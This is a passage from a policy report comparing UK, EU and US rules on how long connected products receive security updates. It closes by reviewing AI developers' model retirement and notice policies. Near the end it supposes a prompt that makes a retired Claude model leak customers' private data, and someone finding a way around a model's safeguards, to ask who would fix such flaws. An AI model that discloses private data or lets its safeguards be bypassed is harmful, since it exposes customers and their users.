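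Two studies give some evidence on whether updates arrive. Dialogic used 15 devices for three months, and seven received no update beyond any installed during set-up, although the tests had found shortcomings that updates could have fixed. The regulator, RDI, checked 14 of the same devices again for *Updates Domotica* (2024). Eight had installed no update between June 2022 and September 2023, and none of the three baby monitors had received one in either study. These gaps do not prove that any maker broke a promise, since the makers may not have known of any flaws to fix. Neither Winkel's nor Amazon's update fields included a time for fixing flaws.

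## The UK rule on publishing support periods

Since 29 April 2024, companies that make connected products for British consumers have had to publish how long those products will get security updates. Britain wrote a specific rule for this and aimed it mainly at manufacturers, whereas the Dutch regulator had to argue that a general consumer law covered updates, and it pressured stores. Manufacturers can choose any support period, so the British rule is a test of whether having to publish the period leads them to lengthen it.

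### What makers have to publish

The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (PSTI) Act 2022 creates the duties and penalties, and the *Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products) Regulations* contain the detail. The Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS) enforces both. According to its guidance, *Regulations: consumer connectable product security*, the rules apply to companies that make a product or sell it under their own name, and importers and retailers have related duties. The rules cover most household products that connect to the internet or a network, including phones. Laptops, desktop computers and most Wi-Fi-only tablets are exempt, as are medical devices, smart meters, electric car chargers and, since February 2025, vehicles.

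The "defined support period" is the minimum time, with an end date, for which security updates will be provided. It covers the device, the software on it and usually the maker's own apps for it. A camera maker therefore generally can't publish a date for the camera and leave out its phone app for viewing the pictures.

Anyone must be able to read the support period free of charge, in English, without asking for it or giving personal details. A reader with no technical knowledge must be able to understand it. If the maker sells the product on its own website, the period must be as prominent as the product's main characteristics. That rules out the help pages and footnotes where FTC staff found some American support periods.

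A maker breaks the rule if it shortens a support period after publishing it. If it extends the period, it has to publish the new one as soon as practicable. The ban on shortening protects people who bought a product because of its support end date, but it also makes it safer for a company to promise two years and add three later than to promise five at the start.

Each product also needs a statement of compliance, which records the support period that applied when the maker first supplied the product. The maker must keep a copy for ten years or for the support period, whichever is longer.

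Since December 2025, a product with a current label from Singapore's cybersecurity scheme, or a basic-level label from Japan's, has automatically counted as meeting the duty to publish. These products may also be exempt from the ban on shortening support and the prominence requirement, because the Regulations expressly apply both to makers that comply by following a European technical standard but do not mention them for labelled products.

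*Cyber security of consumer IoT* (2024), a survey of manufacturers for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), puts the maximum fine for breaking the rule at £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. A company that continues the breach can be fined up to £20,000 more for each day.

### What the rule leaves out

The Regulations set no minimum support period. KBY Technologies' *Phone Security Updates* (2026), an article on a small news site, compared phones in eight makers' UK online stores on 30 November 2026. The cheapest phone on Motorola's site, the £70 moto e15, was due to get security updates only until December 2026. Motorola gave this date on the product page, as the rule intends, and could legally keep selling the phone.

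The rule also sets no deadline for fixing a reported flaw. A maker must publish a contact for security reports and say when the person reporting a flaw will receive an acknowledgement and status updates. Nanit's *UK PSTI statement of compliance* promises buyers of its baby monitors two years of updates from the date of purchase and promises a reply to security reports within 10 business days, but the summary of its commitments gives no time for a repair. A company could meet the requirement for status updates by telling a researcher every month for a year that it was still working on the problem. The British rule requires only one of the two promises on the label that Morgner and colleagues designed, the end date.

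The Regulations forbid a manufacturer to shorten the published support period, but they do not separately require it to produce updates during that period. If a company stops work on a product in 2027 but leaves 2030 on its website as the end date for support, it has arguably shortened the period, though the wording is unclear on this.

Makers do not have to print the date on the box. The government considered a labelling scheme and dropped it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a policy group. The government also turned down requests from Which?, a British consumer association, to require the information at the point of sale and to consider a minimum support period. The prominence requirement applies only to the maker's own website, and many people shop elsewhere. The researchers working for DSIT mapped 416 brands and found that 88% were on sale through online marketplaces,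 while 72% were sold through the company's own online shop. More than a quarter of brands therefore had no online shop of their own where the requirement could apply. In the British experiment by Johnson and colleagues, by contrast, the label appeared next to the price.

Marketplaces have no duty to check that other companies' products comply. For *Online marketplaces flooded with illegal smart tech*, Which? searched three sites for wireless cameras and smart doorbells in the first two days of the new rule. It looked for a published update policy for the first 50 new products in each search, or as many as it could find.

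| Marketplace | Listings checked | No compliant update policy |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 100 | 68 (68%) |
| eBay | 100 | 98 (98%) |
| Temu | 82 | 82 (100%) |

Most of the products had no brand, so there was no company website where a policy could appear. The wireless cameras on Temu cost £15.50 on average. Products like these may be the least likely to get updates, and a rule about what manufacturers publish has little effect when nobody can identify the manufacturer. Temu said that in future it would list smart products only from sellers who could prove they complied.

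The rule also covers only consumer products. The government consulted separately on connected devices for businesses and responded in April 2026 by asking makers to follow voluntary security principles, as SCL's *This week’s Tech-law round-up* (2026) reports.

### Manufacturers before the deadline

Between November 2023 and April 2024, researchers working for DSIT tried to find out how ready manufacturers were to comply. They identified 394 manufacturers and persuaded 33 to take part, a response rate of 8%. Contact details were hard to find, and some companies worried about the consequences of admitting that they did not yet comply.

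| Requirement | Already in place for all products | "Very likely" to comply by the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Contact for security reports | 19 of 33 (58%) | 85% |
| Secure passwords | 17 of 33 (52%) | 76% |
| Published support period | 9 of 33 (27%) | 64% |

Thirteen makers planned to introduce the support period within a certain time, and another seven intended to do so soon but didn't know when.

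Manufacturers generally found the other two requirements straightforward. They had more trouble setting a minimum support period for each product because of their complex global supply chains. For example, a camera manufacturer can't safely promise five years of updates if its chip supplier will fix the chip's software for only three. Manufacturers also mentioned small differences between the UK requirements and those they expected in the EU. And because the Act covers anything still on sale, including products designed before the rule existed, they feared they would have to scrap some of the stock already in warehouses and shops.

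The researchers also looked at what 70 companies had made public, and for 34 of them could not establish whether the company had published a support period. Some of the 34 may have published one, but shoppers are unlikely to find it if the researchers could not.

Nine in 33 is 27%, but even if the sample had been random, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 44%. The sample was not random, and companies that were behind had a reason not to take part, so the true share may well have been lower than 27%. The survey shows that publishing a support period was harder than publishing an email address. Because it ended as the rule began, it cannot show what the rule achieved.

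### Publication before and after

Two surveys by Which? come closer to a before-and-after comparison. *Big brands leave consumers in the dark over smart product updates* reports results for 224 brands shortly before the rule took effect on 29 April 2024, and *How long will your smart tech last?* reports results for 128 brands soon after.

| Update policy | Before the rule (224 brands) | After the rule (128 brands) |
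|---|---|---|
| Clear | 31% | 59% |
| Vague or unclear | 11% | 18% |
| No policy or no answer | 58% | 23% |

The share of brands with a clear policy nearly doubled, from 31% to 59%, but the number rose only from about 69 of 224 brands to about 76 of 128. If most of the brands missing from the second survey were ones that had never answered, the increase could come largely from the change in sample. In the second survey, Which? also searched websites as well as asking the brands, which would turn up more policies. But it looked for a clear end date, whereas in the first survey it had accepted a number of years.

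Changes at individual brands are better evidence. Beko and AEG had never given Which? a clear policy, and TP-Link and V-Tech had repeatedly said nothing, but all four had published support periods by the time of the second survey. Which? found no policy for Nanit in 2024, but the company has since published its two-year promise. The rule probably did get more makers to publish, since several long-silent companies are unlikely to have published within months of a legal deadline by coincidence.

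Which?, a campaigning organisation, judged that many brands still did not comply. It found no policy for 29 of the 128, including Netatmo and Alcatel, and thought another 23 were unclear about what they guaranteed. It blamed the government for drafting the rule loosely and OPSS for not giving makers clear guidance. Neither a court nor the regulator has confirmed its judgements about compliance, which date from the rule's first weeks. Nobody appears to have repeated the count since.

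The requirement to publish a contact for security reports may have had more success. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law cites research from November 2023 in which 76% of 446 device makers offered no way to report a flaw. Higginbotham (2026) reports in *Some smart home companies still lag on security basics* that 84% of the 80 smart-home manufacturers in an American check had a contact that researchers could easily find. The samples differ too much for us to tell how large the improvement was or whether British law caused it.

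Mandatory publication has made it easier for reviewers to mark down products whose support has ended. Before the rule, Which? withdrew its "Best Buy" recommendation from phones that no longer received updates. It did not do the same for washing machines, because marking down brands whose stated support had ended would have rewarded brands that gave no end date. Which? said it would reconsider once every brand had to publish its support period. It had also criticised Google for not saying clearly when support for its Nest thermostats would end, and Google then added an end date.

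### Enforcement and review

OPSS can fine a company and can order it to comply, stop selling a product or recall it. In its guidance, OPSS promises to be "pragmatic and proportionate" and to take account of how new the law is.

OPSS publishes its formal enforcement actions, and none of the 20 it lists for the year to March 2026 was under the connected-product rules. The 15 from April to September 2025 mostly concern glass and plywood for construction. The five from October 2025 to March 2026 include one about an ethernet cable, which OPSS took off the market because of its fire rating.

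These lists do not include informal work. Squire Patton Boggs' *OPSS delivery report 2025-2026* (2026), a law firm's summary of the regulator's annual report, says that OPSS resolved more than 14,000 cases that year across everything it regulates, mostly through advice and guidance. Some of those cases may have involved support periods. It also says OPSS is expanding its work on connected products. Even so, a manufacturer checking that year's lists would have found no example of what happens to companies without a published support period.

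OPSS also depends partly on outsiders to report breaches of the rule. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law doubted that OPSS could track every manufacturer and encouraged security researchers and users to report those that did not comply. Outsiders can easily report a missing support period, but a missed update is much harder to spot because they have to know that the product has a flaw and that the maker has not fixed it.

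The government has begun an interim review of the rules. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport, which has taken over the policy from DSIT, invited manufacturers, importers and retailers to a discussion on 14 August 2026, according to TechWorks' *UK DDCMS* (2026). The IoT Security Foundation, which organised the event, listed the topics as dealing with the government and OPSS, the difficulty and cost of complying, the effects on businesses and consumers, and the response to new EU law. It did not list the length of support as a separate topic. The government does not appear to have published any findings by early December 2026. The Regulations require a first full report by April 2029.

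### Whether support periods have become longer

For a few brands, we can compare what Which? found before and after the rule took effect. The earlier figures for Hisense and HP come from a survey that Which? released soon after the Act passed in December 2022, as reported in Digital TV News' *Smart TVs may lose support after only two years, Which? finds* and by DIGIT, a technology news site. The other earlier figures come from the survey just before the rule took effect.

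| Brand and product | Before | After 29 April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| LG washing machines | 2 years from launch | 5 years |
| Hisense televisions | 10 years | 2 years from launch |
| HP printers | 3 years | 3 years |
| Miele washing machines | 10 years | 10 years |
| V-Tech baby monitors | No policy | 4 years from purchase |
| TP-Link smart plugs | No policy | 3 years after sales end |
| AEG tumble dryers | No policy | 2 years |
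| Beko tumble dryers | No policy | 1 year |

LG's published support period more than doubled, Hisense's fell by four fifths, and HP's and Miele's stayed the same. The table includes only brands for which both figures were available, so it cannot show which kind of change was more common.

LG raised its published support period from two years to five within months of the deadline, after Which? had publicly called the two years "woeful". But LG had already told Which? that it was still supporting washing machines launched more than two years earlier. Some of the increase may therefore be support that LG already provided and has now put in writing. That is useful to buyers, but disclosure may have gained them fewer extra years than the table suggests.

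Hisense fits the opposite prediction, that companies will promise less once the promise is binding and they can't shorten the support period later. But it may have given Which? an expected support period the first time and a guaranteed minimum the second. Hisense's reasons are not public, and one company is too few to show that the rule shortened support.

For the four brands that had no earlier policy, the table doesn't show whether support periods became longer or shorter. Beko, for example, may have been updating its tumble dryers for six months or for six years before it published a figure of one year.

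A published minimum is also a poor measure of the support customers get. Google's guaranteed support for its Nest Protect smoke alarm ended in June 2020, but Which? found the alarm still on sale in 2024, and Google said it was still receiving critical security updates. A maker can reduce such unpromised support without changing anything it has published.

Makers also count from different starting points. If a camera goes on sale in 2022 and is withdrawn in 2026, support for five years from launch ends in 2027, while support for three years from withdrawal ends in 2029. Although the rule requires an end date, many of the policies that Which? listed still depended on when the product was launched, bought or withdrawn.

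Premium phones are one of the few products with a more recent figure. Which? reported in 2024 that Google and Samsung supported theirs for seven years. In November 2026, KBY Technologies found that both companies' flagship phones would get updates until 2033, again about seven years.

The rule has probably led more manufacturers to publish support periods, but there is no good evidence that it has made those periods longer or shorter overall. The statements of compliance could help show whether it has, because they record each product's original support period. The review team could ask a sample of manufacturers for their statements and compare the support periods of cameras each company launched in 2024 with those of cameras it launched in 2026. The team would still have to separate the effect of publication from that of the coming EU minimum, since a company that sells the same camera in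 the UK and the EU may lengthen support to meet that minimum.

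## A legal minimum in the EU and a voluntary label in the US

Britain lets makers choose any support period as long as they publish it. From 11 December 2027, the EU will generally require makers to support new connected products for at least five years. The United States has planned a voluntary label that would show how long support lasts, but no product carries it yet. It is too early to measure how either policy has affected support periods, except perhaps for phones, which have had their own EU rule since June 2025.

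### How makers must set the period

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network, whether the buyer is a household or a business. It generally does not cover software that customers use only over the internet, including AI models offered that way.

The minimum support period is five years, and many products should get more. A maker must choose a period that reflects how long people will probably use the product. It must consider what users reasonably expect, what the product is for, and any EU law on the product's lifetime. It may also consider what competitors offer and how long suppliers will support the main components. The Act mentions routers, operating systems and video-editing software as products that people often use for more than five years.

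The exception is for products with a shorter life, which need support only for as long as people will probably use them. The Act's example is a contact-tracing app that is useful only during a pandemic. The maker is the first to estimate a product's life, so a company might call its €15 camera a two-year product. But it would have to record its reasons and show them to the authorities on request, and it would struggle to argue that buyers expect to throw a camera away after two years. National authorities will also publish average support periods for each type of product. If makers' periods look too short, the European Commission can set a minimum for that type.

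Makers must also state the end date, with at least the month and year, in an easily accessible way at the time of purchase. Where technically feasible, the product must notify its user when support has ended. A camera could do this through its phone app, which would reach people who didn't read the packaging.

A company that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

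### When the five years start

The European Commission published non-binding guidance on the Act in July 2026. *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* confirms that the main obligations still start in December 2027.

The support period runs from the day the maker first supplies a product for distribution or use in the EU, which may be long before a shopper buys it. *CRA Support Period FAQ* (2026), a summary of Commission documents by the compliance company Sorena AI, explains how this works for hardware. If a maker supplies a batch of cameras to a distributor in January 2028 with five years of support, support ends in January 2033. A second batch of the same model, supplied in January 2030, needs its own support period. But shops can keep selling cameras from the first batch, even after January 2033. Someone who buys one in January 2032 gets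 only a year of updates, so shoppers will still need to check the end date.

For software sold separately from a device, the support period starts when the maker first supplies that version in the EU. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final guidance, says later downloads of the same version do not count as new products. An update creates a new product if it changes what the software is for or significantly alters its security risks. The maker must then reassess the support period but does not automatically have to extend it.

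Products that makers put on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from the minimum unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. In November 2027, a maker could supply distributors with a large stock of cameras that come with only two years of support, and shops could legally sell them for years.

### Fixing and reporting flaws

During the support period, makers must fix vulnerabilities "without delay" and provide security updates free of charge. Where technically feasible, they must supply security updates separately from updates that change how the product works. This would help people who avoid updates because they dislike such changes. Makers must also test their products regularly and keep each security update available for at least ten years or until support ends, whichever is later.

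"Without delay" sets no deadline in days, so buyers have no repair time to compare, and a regulator would have to argue about whether a particular repair took too long.

The Act does set deadlines for reporting, which have applied since 11 September 2026. A maker that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product has 24 hours to send an early warning to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must send them more details within 72 hours, and it must also inform affected users. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other protective measure becomes available, so the 14 days never start if the maker produces neither.

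The reporting duty also applies to products put on the market before December 2027. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that makers must keep reporting after the support period ends, although they no longer have to fix flaws. If a maker learned in 2034 that attackers were taking over cameras whose support ended in 2033, it would have to report this within a day but would not have to fix the flaw.

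### Why phone makers promise seven years

A separate EU rule, Commission Regulation 2023/1670, has applied to phones since 20 June 2025. It is one of the EU's ecodesign laws, which aim to make products last longer and use less energy. Makers must keep operating system updates available for free for at least five years after they stop putting a model on the market. A company that supplies a model from January 2026 to January 2028 must therefore keep updates available until at least January 2033, seven years after launch.

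This rule also comes close to setting a deadline for fixes. Phone makers have four months to get a security update to their users after the operating system's developer releases it. But the duty applies to makers "if they provide" updates, so a maker could argue that the rule does not oblige it to produce any.

Google and Samsung now promise much longer support than they did in 2020, so their announcements can be compared with the dates of the rules:

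| Date | Phone makers | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Samsung promises four years of security updates | |
| October 2021 | Google raises its promise from three years to five with the Pixel 6 | |
| February 2022 | Samsung promises five years with the Galaxy S22 | |
| August 2022 | | Commission publishes a draft of the phone rule with five years of security updates |
| August 2023 | | EU publishes the final phone rule |
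| October 2023 | Google promises seven years with the Pixel 8 | |
| January 2024 | Samsung promises seven years with the Galaxy S24 | |
| April 2024 | | UK rule takes effect |
| June 2025 | | EU phone rule takes effect |

Both companies were promising seven years of support before either rule took effect. The UK rule is an unlikely cause, because it sets no minimum and both companies were already advertising their support periods. The EU rule could have influenced them in advance. Google announced its seven years about five weeks after the EU published the final text, and seven years is roughly what the rule requires for a phone sold for two years. But the increases in 2021 and early 2022 came before the draft, and the companies also promised seven years to customers in the United States, where no such rule applied. They may have found it easier to have one policy everywhere.

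Competition explains the timing of Samsung's last increase well, since Samsung matched Google within four months. Both companies also used long support to advertise expensive phones, whose buyers may keep them for years or want to resell them.

Hardware probably made the longer promises cheaper to keep. A phone maker needs its chip supplier's help to keep updating the software that runs the chip. In December 2020 Google and the chip maker Qualcomm announced changes that would allow four years of security updates on new Qualcomm chips, and Samsung promised four years two months later. Google went from three years to five with its first phone to use a chip it designed. However, Samsung promised seven years for phones with Qualcomm chips, so a maker does not need its own chip to promise that much.

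Makers probably promised longer support because better chip support made it affordable and competition made it attractive. The coming EU rule may also have influenced the final step to seven years. The dates alone cannot show how much each factor contributed. Cheap phones would be a better test, because their makers rarely compete on support. If makers promise longer support for the same cheap models in the EU than in Britain, where Motorola's £70 phone was about to lose its updates, the EU minimum is the likely reason.

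### The American label

The United States has no general rule requiring makers to state a support period. FTC staff found no support period on 89% of the product pages they checked. They then searched the web and still found no support period or end date for 133 of the 184 products (72%).

The US Cyber Trust Mark is meant to give shoppers this information. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications and radio equipment, adopted the rules for the label in 2024. A maker that wants the label has an approved laboratory test its product and applies to a private company that the FCC has authorised to grant it. The product would carry a logo and a QR code linking to a page that gives either the date until which the maker promises to find and fix critical flaws or a statement that the product is unsupported.

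Shoppers would therefore have to scan a code to find the date, and fewer are likely to do that than to notice a date printed on the box. The Australian responses to the shield icon suggest that the logo may have more influence.

The programme has had trouble getting started. In December 2024 the FCC chose UL Solutions, a product-testing company, to coordinate the private companies that would grant the label. The FCC began investigating the company's ties to China in 2025, and UL Solutions withdrew that December. In October 2026 FCC commissioner Olivia Trusty took charge of the launch. *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that officials were still working on testing requirements and oversight.

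The FCC has also proposed that makers renew each product's certification every three years. According to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026), the agency may require more frequent checks for baby monitors, home cameras and products marketed to children. The public can comment until 23 December 2026. Renewal would give someone outside the company a regular chance to check that a product still meets the programme's requirements, which the British rule does not provide. It would also make the label more expensive to keep.

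Government purchasing could give makers a stronger reason to apply. A June 2025 executive order called for federal agencies, by 4 January 2027, to require the label on consumer devices they buy. Trusty hopes for labelled products by late October 2027, so agencies may have none to buy when the January deadline arrives.

### A camera with two years of support

The differences are easiest to see for a maker that wants to sell a camera with two years of support, although people will probably use it for at least five:

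| | UK disclosure rule | EU minimum | US voluntary label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the maker sell the camera? | Yes | No, for units first supplied from December 2027 | Yes |
| Where must the end date appear? | Publicly, and prominently on the maker's own shop pages | Wherever the customer buys it | Nowhere, unless the maker joins the scheme |
| Who pays for longer support? | Buyers who choose it | Potentially all buyers, through higher prices | Buyers who choose it, and who may also pay for testing |

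Only the EU minimum removes the camera from the market, though shops may still sell old stock. Enforcing it also depends on finding the seller, which is hard for unbranded cameras on online marketplaces. A maker that ignores a duty to publish a date may also ignore a duty to provide five years of updates. EU authorities can also pursue importers and distributors, which have their own duties under the Act.

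This camera probably won't carry a voluntary label. A maker that offers two years of support has little reason to pay for a laboratory test, unless the logo attracts enough buyers who never scan the code.

Publishing a date costs the maker very little. Under a disclosure rule or a voluntary label, owners of the two-year camera still face the risk of a break-in from the third year, and attackers could use a compromised camera against other people. The EU minimum reduces these risks by making the maker pay for longer support, and the maker will try to recover that expense through the price.

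### Objections to a fixed minimum

A five-year minimum adds to the supply-chain problem that manufacturers described to DSIT's researchers. The Act lets makers consider their suppliers' support periods, but they cannot offer less than five years just because a chip supplier stops sooner. Many suppliers will face the same minimum, however, because the Act also applies to components sold separately. It names microprocessors among the products that often need more than five years of support. Camera makers should therefore find it easier to get long support from suppliers after 2027, though a small company will still have little power over a large chip maker.

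Tsai (2026), in the blog post *Cyber Resilience Act*, quotes a different complaint from the software developer Ron Elemans, who objects to having to provide free updates for five years without changing which operating systems an app needs. Elemans also believes that the five years start again whenever somebody buys the app, but under the Commission's guidance, later downloads of the same version do not restart the period.

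The first point is partly right. After releasing a substantially modified version, a developer can stop fixing flaws in older ones, as long as their users can upgrade for free and without paying to change their hardware or other software. If the new version requires a newer computer, the developer has to keep fixing the old version until its support period ends. Small companies get little relief. The Act exempts them from fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline, but they have the same five-year minimum as Google.

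The minimum may also make people pay for support they do not want. In the earlier invented example, four extra years of updates cost the maker €25 per camera. At the same rate, extending support from two years to five would cost about €19. If the maker adds all of that to the price, a shopper who values the three extra years at €10 is €9 worse off. Such shoppers are probably common among buyers of products like the weather station in the German study.

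This calculation counts only the benefit to the shopper. If the three extra years also prevent €15 of harm to strangers by keeping the camera out of a botnet, they are worth €25 in total and cost €19. Neither the shopper nor the maker would count that €15, so a minimum can be justified even when well-informed buyers would choose less support. No one has measured the real figure, and it surely differs between a camera and a weather station. The Act's single five-year minimum does not reflect that difference, although the Commission can add minimums for particular types of product.

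A legal minimum also cannot guarantee support from a company that no longer exists. A maker that is closing down and can no longer comply only has to warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its customers. The Act encourages makers to consider releasing their source code when support ends so that others can keep fixing flaws, but does not require it.

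## What AI developers already publish about how long a model lasts

The largest AI developers and cloud companies voluntarily tell customers how long hosted models will last, since software that depends on a retired model can stop working. The dates cover only availability. None of these companies commits in its lifecycle policy to keep providing safety fixes until a model retires, or to deliver them within a set time.

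### What each company promises

Anthropic gives its active models an earliest retirement date, normally one year after launch. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026 and will retire "not sooner than" 9 November 2027. This date appears under the heading "Tentative retirement date", so it is unclear how firm the commitment is. Anthropic also gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed its earliest retirement date in October 2026 and was still active in early December, so its customers can now count on only 60 days' notice.

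OpenAI promises notice before it retires a model but no minimum lifetime, so in principle it could announce a model's retirement the day after launching it. Generally available models, meaning full releases rather than previews, get at least six months' notice. Image generators and specialised versions, such as those for coding, get at least three months, and previews may get only about two weeks.

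Microsoft sells access to models from OpenAI and other developers through its Foundry service. When a generally available model launches there, Microsoft sets its retirement date for 18 months later, although some developers choose a shorter period, such as 12 months. Microsoft sends a reminder at least 60 days before a model retires and does not grant extensions.

Customers' software can also read Microsoft's date, which could prevent copying errors like those in the Dutch stores. But the term "Deprecated" is confusing, because in Microsoft's documentation it describes a model that still works for existing customers, while in the data that software reads it describes a model that has already retired.

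Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026. Each model's information page shows, where applicable, a date before which AWS will not withdraw the model and a notice period of six months (for most models) or 45 days. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has no earliest withdrawal date on Bedrock and follows OpenAI's own terms.

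Google offers its Gemini models through the Gemini API and Google Cloud. According to its May 2026 policy, Google Cloud announces a model's retirement date only after the next stable version is out.

| Company | Earliest end date given at launch | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One year after launch | 60 days |
| OpenAI | None | Six months, or less for specialised, image and preview models |
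| Microsoft | 18 months after launch for most models | 60 days, or 30 for previews |
| AWS (newer models) | Varies by model, where given | Six months or 45 days |
| Google Cloud | None | None stated |

Even Microsoft's 18 months is less than a third of the five years that the EU will require for most connected products. The comparison is unfair to AI companies, because a customer can switch models without buying new hardware. The customer still has to test its software with the new model, so several of these companies tell customers to start testing well before the retirement date.

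Some customers also lose access to a model, or can't get it, before the published end date. Microsoft stops accepting new customers for a model 12 months after launch. AWS stops accepting them when a model's notice period begins, and existing customers may lose access if they don't use the model for 15 days. An online shop that closes for three weeks could reopen to find that its customer-service assistant no longer works, months before the model's official end date.

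### What the policies say about fixes

Anthropic describes an active model as "fully supported" and says a Legacy model no longer receives "updates", but it doesn't say whether either term covers safety fixes. Its description of a "Deprecated" model, one with an announced retirement, does not mention updates. Claude Opus 4.5 has this status until it retires on 22 January 2027. If somebody found a way around its safeguards in December, a customer could not tell from the policy whether to expect a fix.

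A model can remain available long after its developer stops promising updates. In autumn 2024, Anthropic listed Claude 2.0 and 2.1 as Legacy. Customers could still use both until July 2025, at least eight months after Anthropic had stopped promising updates.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* similarly defined legacy models as those that "no longer receive updates". By November, OpenAI had dropped the term from its list of statuses without adding anything about updates.

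Microsoft comes closest to mentioning security fixes. It says that a generally available model's weights are fixed, which limits what a repair can change, and that "runtime patches for security vulnerabilities don't affect outputs". These patches fix the software that runs the model, and Microsoft does not promise to supply them within a certain time. Because they don't change the model's answers, they would not stop it from giving a dangerous one.

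AWS says that the developer of an active model is "actively working on this version", but it does not say what the work involves or commit the developer to any of it.

Google Cloud describes a stable model as "supported for production use" from its release date until its retirement, but does not say whether support includes safety fixes. It does publish ordinary security fixes for other software. In July 2026, its *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* described a flaw in web applications that customers had created with one of its tools before 1 July. Google Cloud told customers to generate the application again and install the new version. This notice resembles a security notice for a connected camera, but the flaw was in the application's code, not in a Gemini model.

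OpenAI and Microsoft do link safety to a model's dates when they reserve the right to retire it early. OpenAI can shorten its notice periods because of safety or compliance concerns, and Microsoft can retire a model on an emergency basis over a security or compliance problem. A customer could therefore lose a model with a serious weakness instead of getting a repaired one. Early retirement protects people from the weakness, but it makes the retirement date even less useful as a promise of support.

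### One model with several retirement dates

A cloud platform may withdraw a model months before or after the developer does. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched on Bedrock before 7 September 2026, warns customers that its dates may differ from the developer's. They often do:

| Model | Developer's own service | Another company's platform |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 14 January 2027 | 31 March 2026 (Microsoft, standard service) |
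| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | 8 April 2027 (AWS) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 8 January 2027 (AWS) |
| Claude Sonnet 3 | 21 July 2025 | 27 November 2026 (AWS in Canada) |

Claude Sonnet 3 remained available in AWS's Canadian region for 16 months after Anthropic retired it from its own service. Customers' own trained versions of a model may have a different end date again. Microsoft will run customers' versions of the August 2024 GPT-4o until October 2027, more than eight months after OpenAI stops doing so.

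When a developer and a cloud provider retire the same model on different dates, it is unclear who is responsible for fixes. Suppose someone discovers in February 2027 that a particular prompt makes Claude Sonnet 4.5 reveal customers' private data. Anthropic will no longer offer the model directly, but AWS customers will still be using it. Neither company's lifecycle policy specifies which of them, if either, would deal with the problem. A support end date from Anthropic would settle this only if it also covered the copies that AWS runs.

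Google's services have also given different dates. In a forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer pointed out that the model had no shutdown date on the Gemini API but was due to retire from Google Cloud on 20 October 2026. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, another customer reported that Google's email gave 20 October for Gemini 2.5 Flash on Google Cloud, while its documentation appeared to give 16 October.

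### Paying to keep an old model

Under AWS's older policy, a retiring model enters "public extended access" after at least three months' notice. This period lasts at least three months, and the model's developer can raise the price during it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 enters it on 8 January 2027 and leaves Bedrock on 8 April. Customers who pay the higher price keep their access, but AWS does not say that they also get fixes. Its policy for newer models does not mention public extended access.

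Other arrangements are private. AWS says a customer may be able to arrange with a model's developer to keep using it after its official end date, and OpenAI says some customers may be able to reserve computing capacity for a model it has otherwise shut down. Neither company publishes a price or says what support is included. A large company might negotiate a promise of fixes this way, but other customers would not know about it.

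The customer with the conflicting dates said that Gemini 2.5 Flash would enter Google's "Extended Lifecycle Access" scheme in October 2026, but the post does not include a price for the scheme. A retirement date was useful to this customer only if a suitable replacement was ready before it. The customer had to keep data processing in Canada and could not find a newer Gemini model that allowed this. Google Cloud made Gemini 3.8 Flash available for processing in Canada on 9 November, about three weeks after the October dates.

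### How the promises have changed

Anthropic has weakened its promises since autumn 2024. At that time, it gave each new model a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least one year away and promised six months' notice before retirement, with an exception for its oldest models. It now gives a "tentative" date and promises 60 days' notice.

Anthropic kept its models available at least until the guaranteed dates. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was guaranteed until June 2025 and stayed available until October. But customers who chose it in autumn 2024, when Anthropic was promising six months' notice, got 76 days. Anthropic gave six months' notice for Claude Opus 3 in June 2025 and has not given that much for any model since. In its last seven announcements, it gave between 60 and 114 days' notice, and more than 76 days only once.

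The British rule bans device makers from shortening a support period after publishing it. No similar rule stopped Anthropic from changing its notice period for models that customers were already using.

OpenAI has also shortened the notice it gives for some models. In June 2026 it gave six months' notice for several image generators. By November it had moved image generators into the three-month group, and that month it announced that GPT Image 2 would shut down in February 2027, less than ten months after its release.

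The change does not explain the short notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave three months' notice that both would shut down on 14 January 2027. Neither is a preview, an image generator or one of the specialised versions that OpenAI lists as examples. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had given six months' notice for GPT-5.1, and in April it had done the same for the first version of GPT-4o. In November, its policy still promised six months' notice for generally available models. OpenAI allows itself to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons, but does not say that either applied. Unless it used that exception, it appears to have missed its own minimum.

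Under its older policy, AWS promised to keep every model on Bedrock for at least 12 months and to give customers at least six months' notice. Both terms now vary by model. Some notice periods under the older policy look much shorter than six months. AWS's table shows the notice period for Claude Sonnet 3 in Mumbai, Singapore and London starting on 10 October 2026 and ending 34 days later, on 13 November. AWS may have warned these customers earlier than the table suggests.

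In March 2026, Google Cloud said it typically released stable models with a retirement date. By late May it had dropped this practice and listed its newest model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, with no retirement date.

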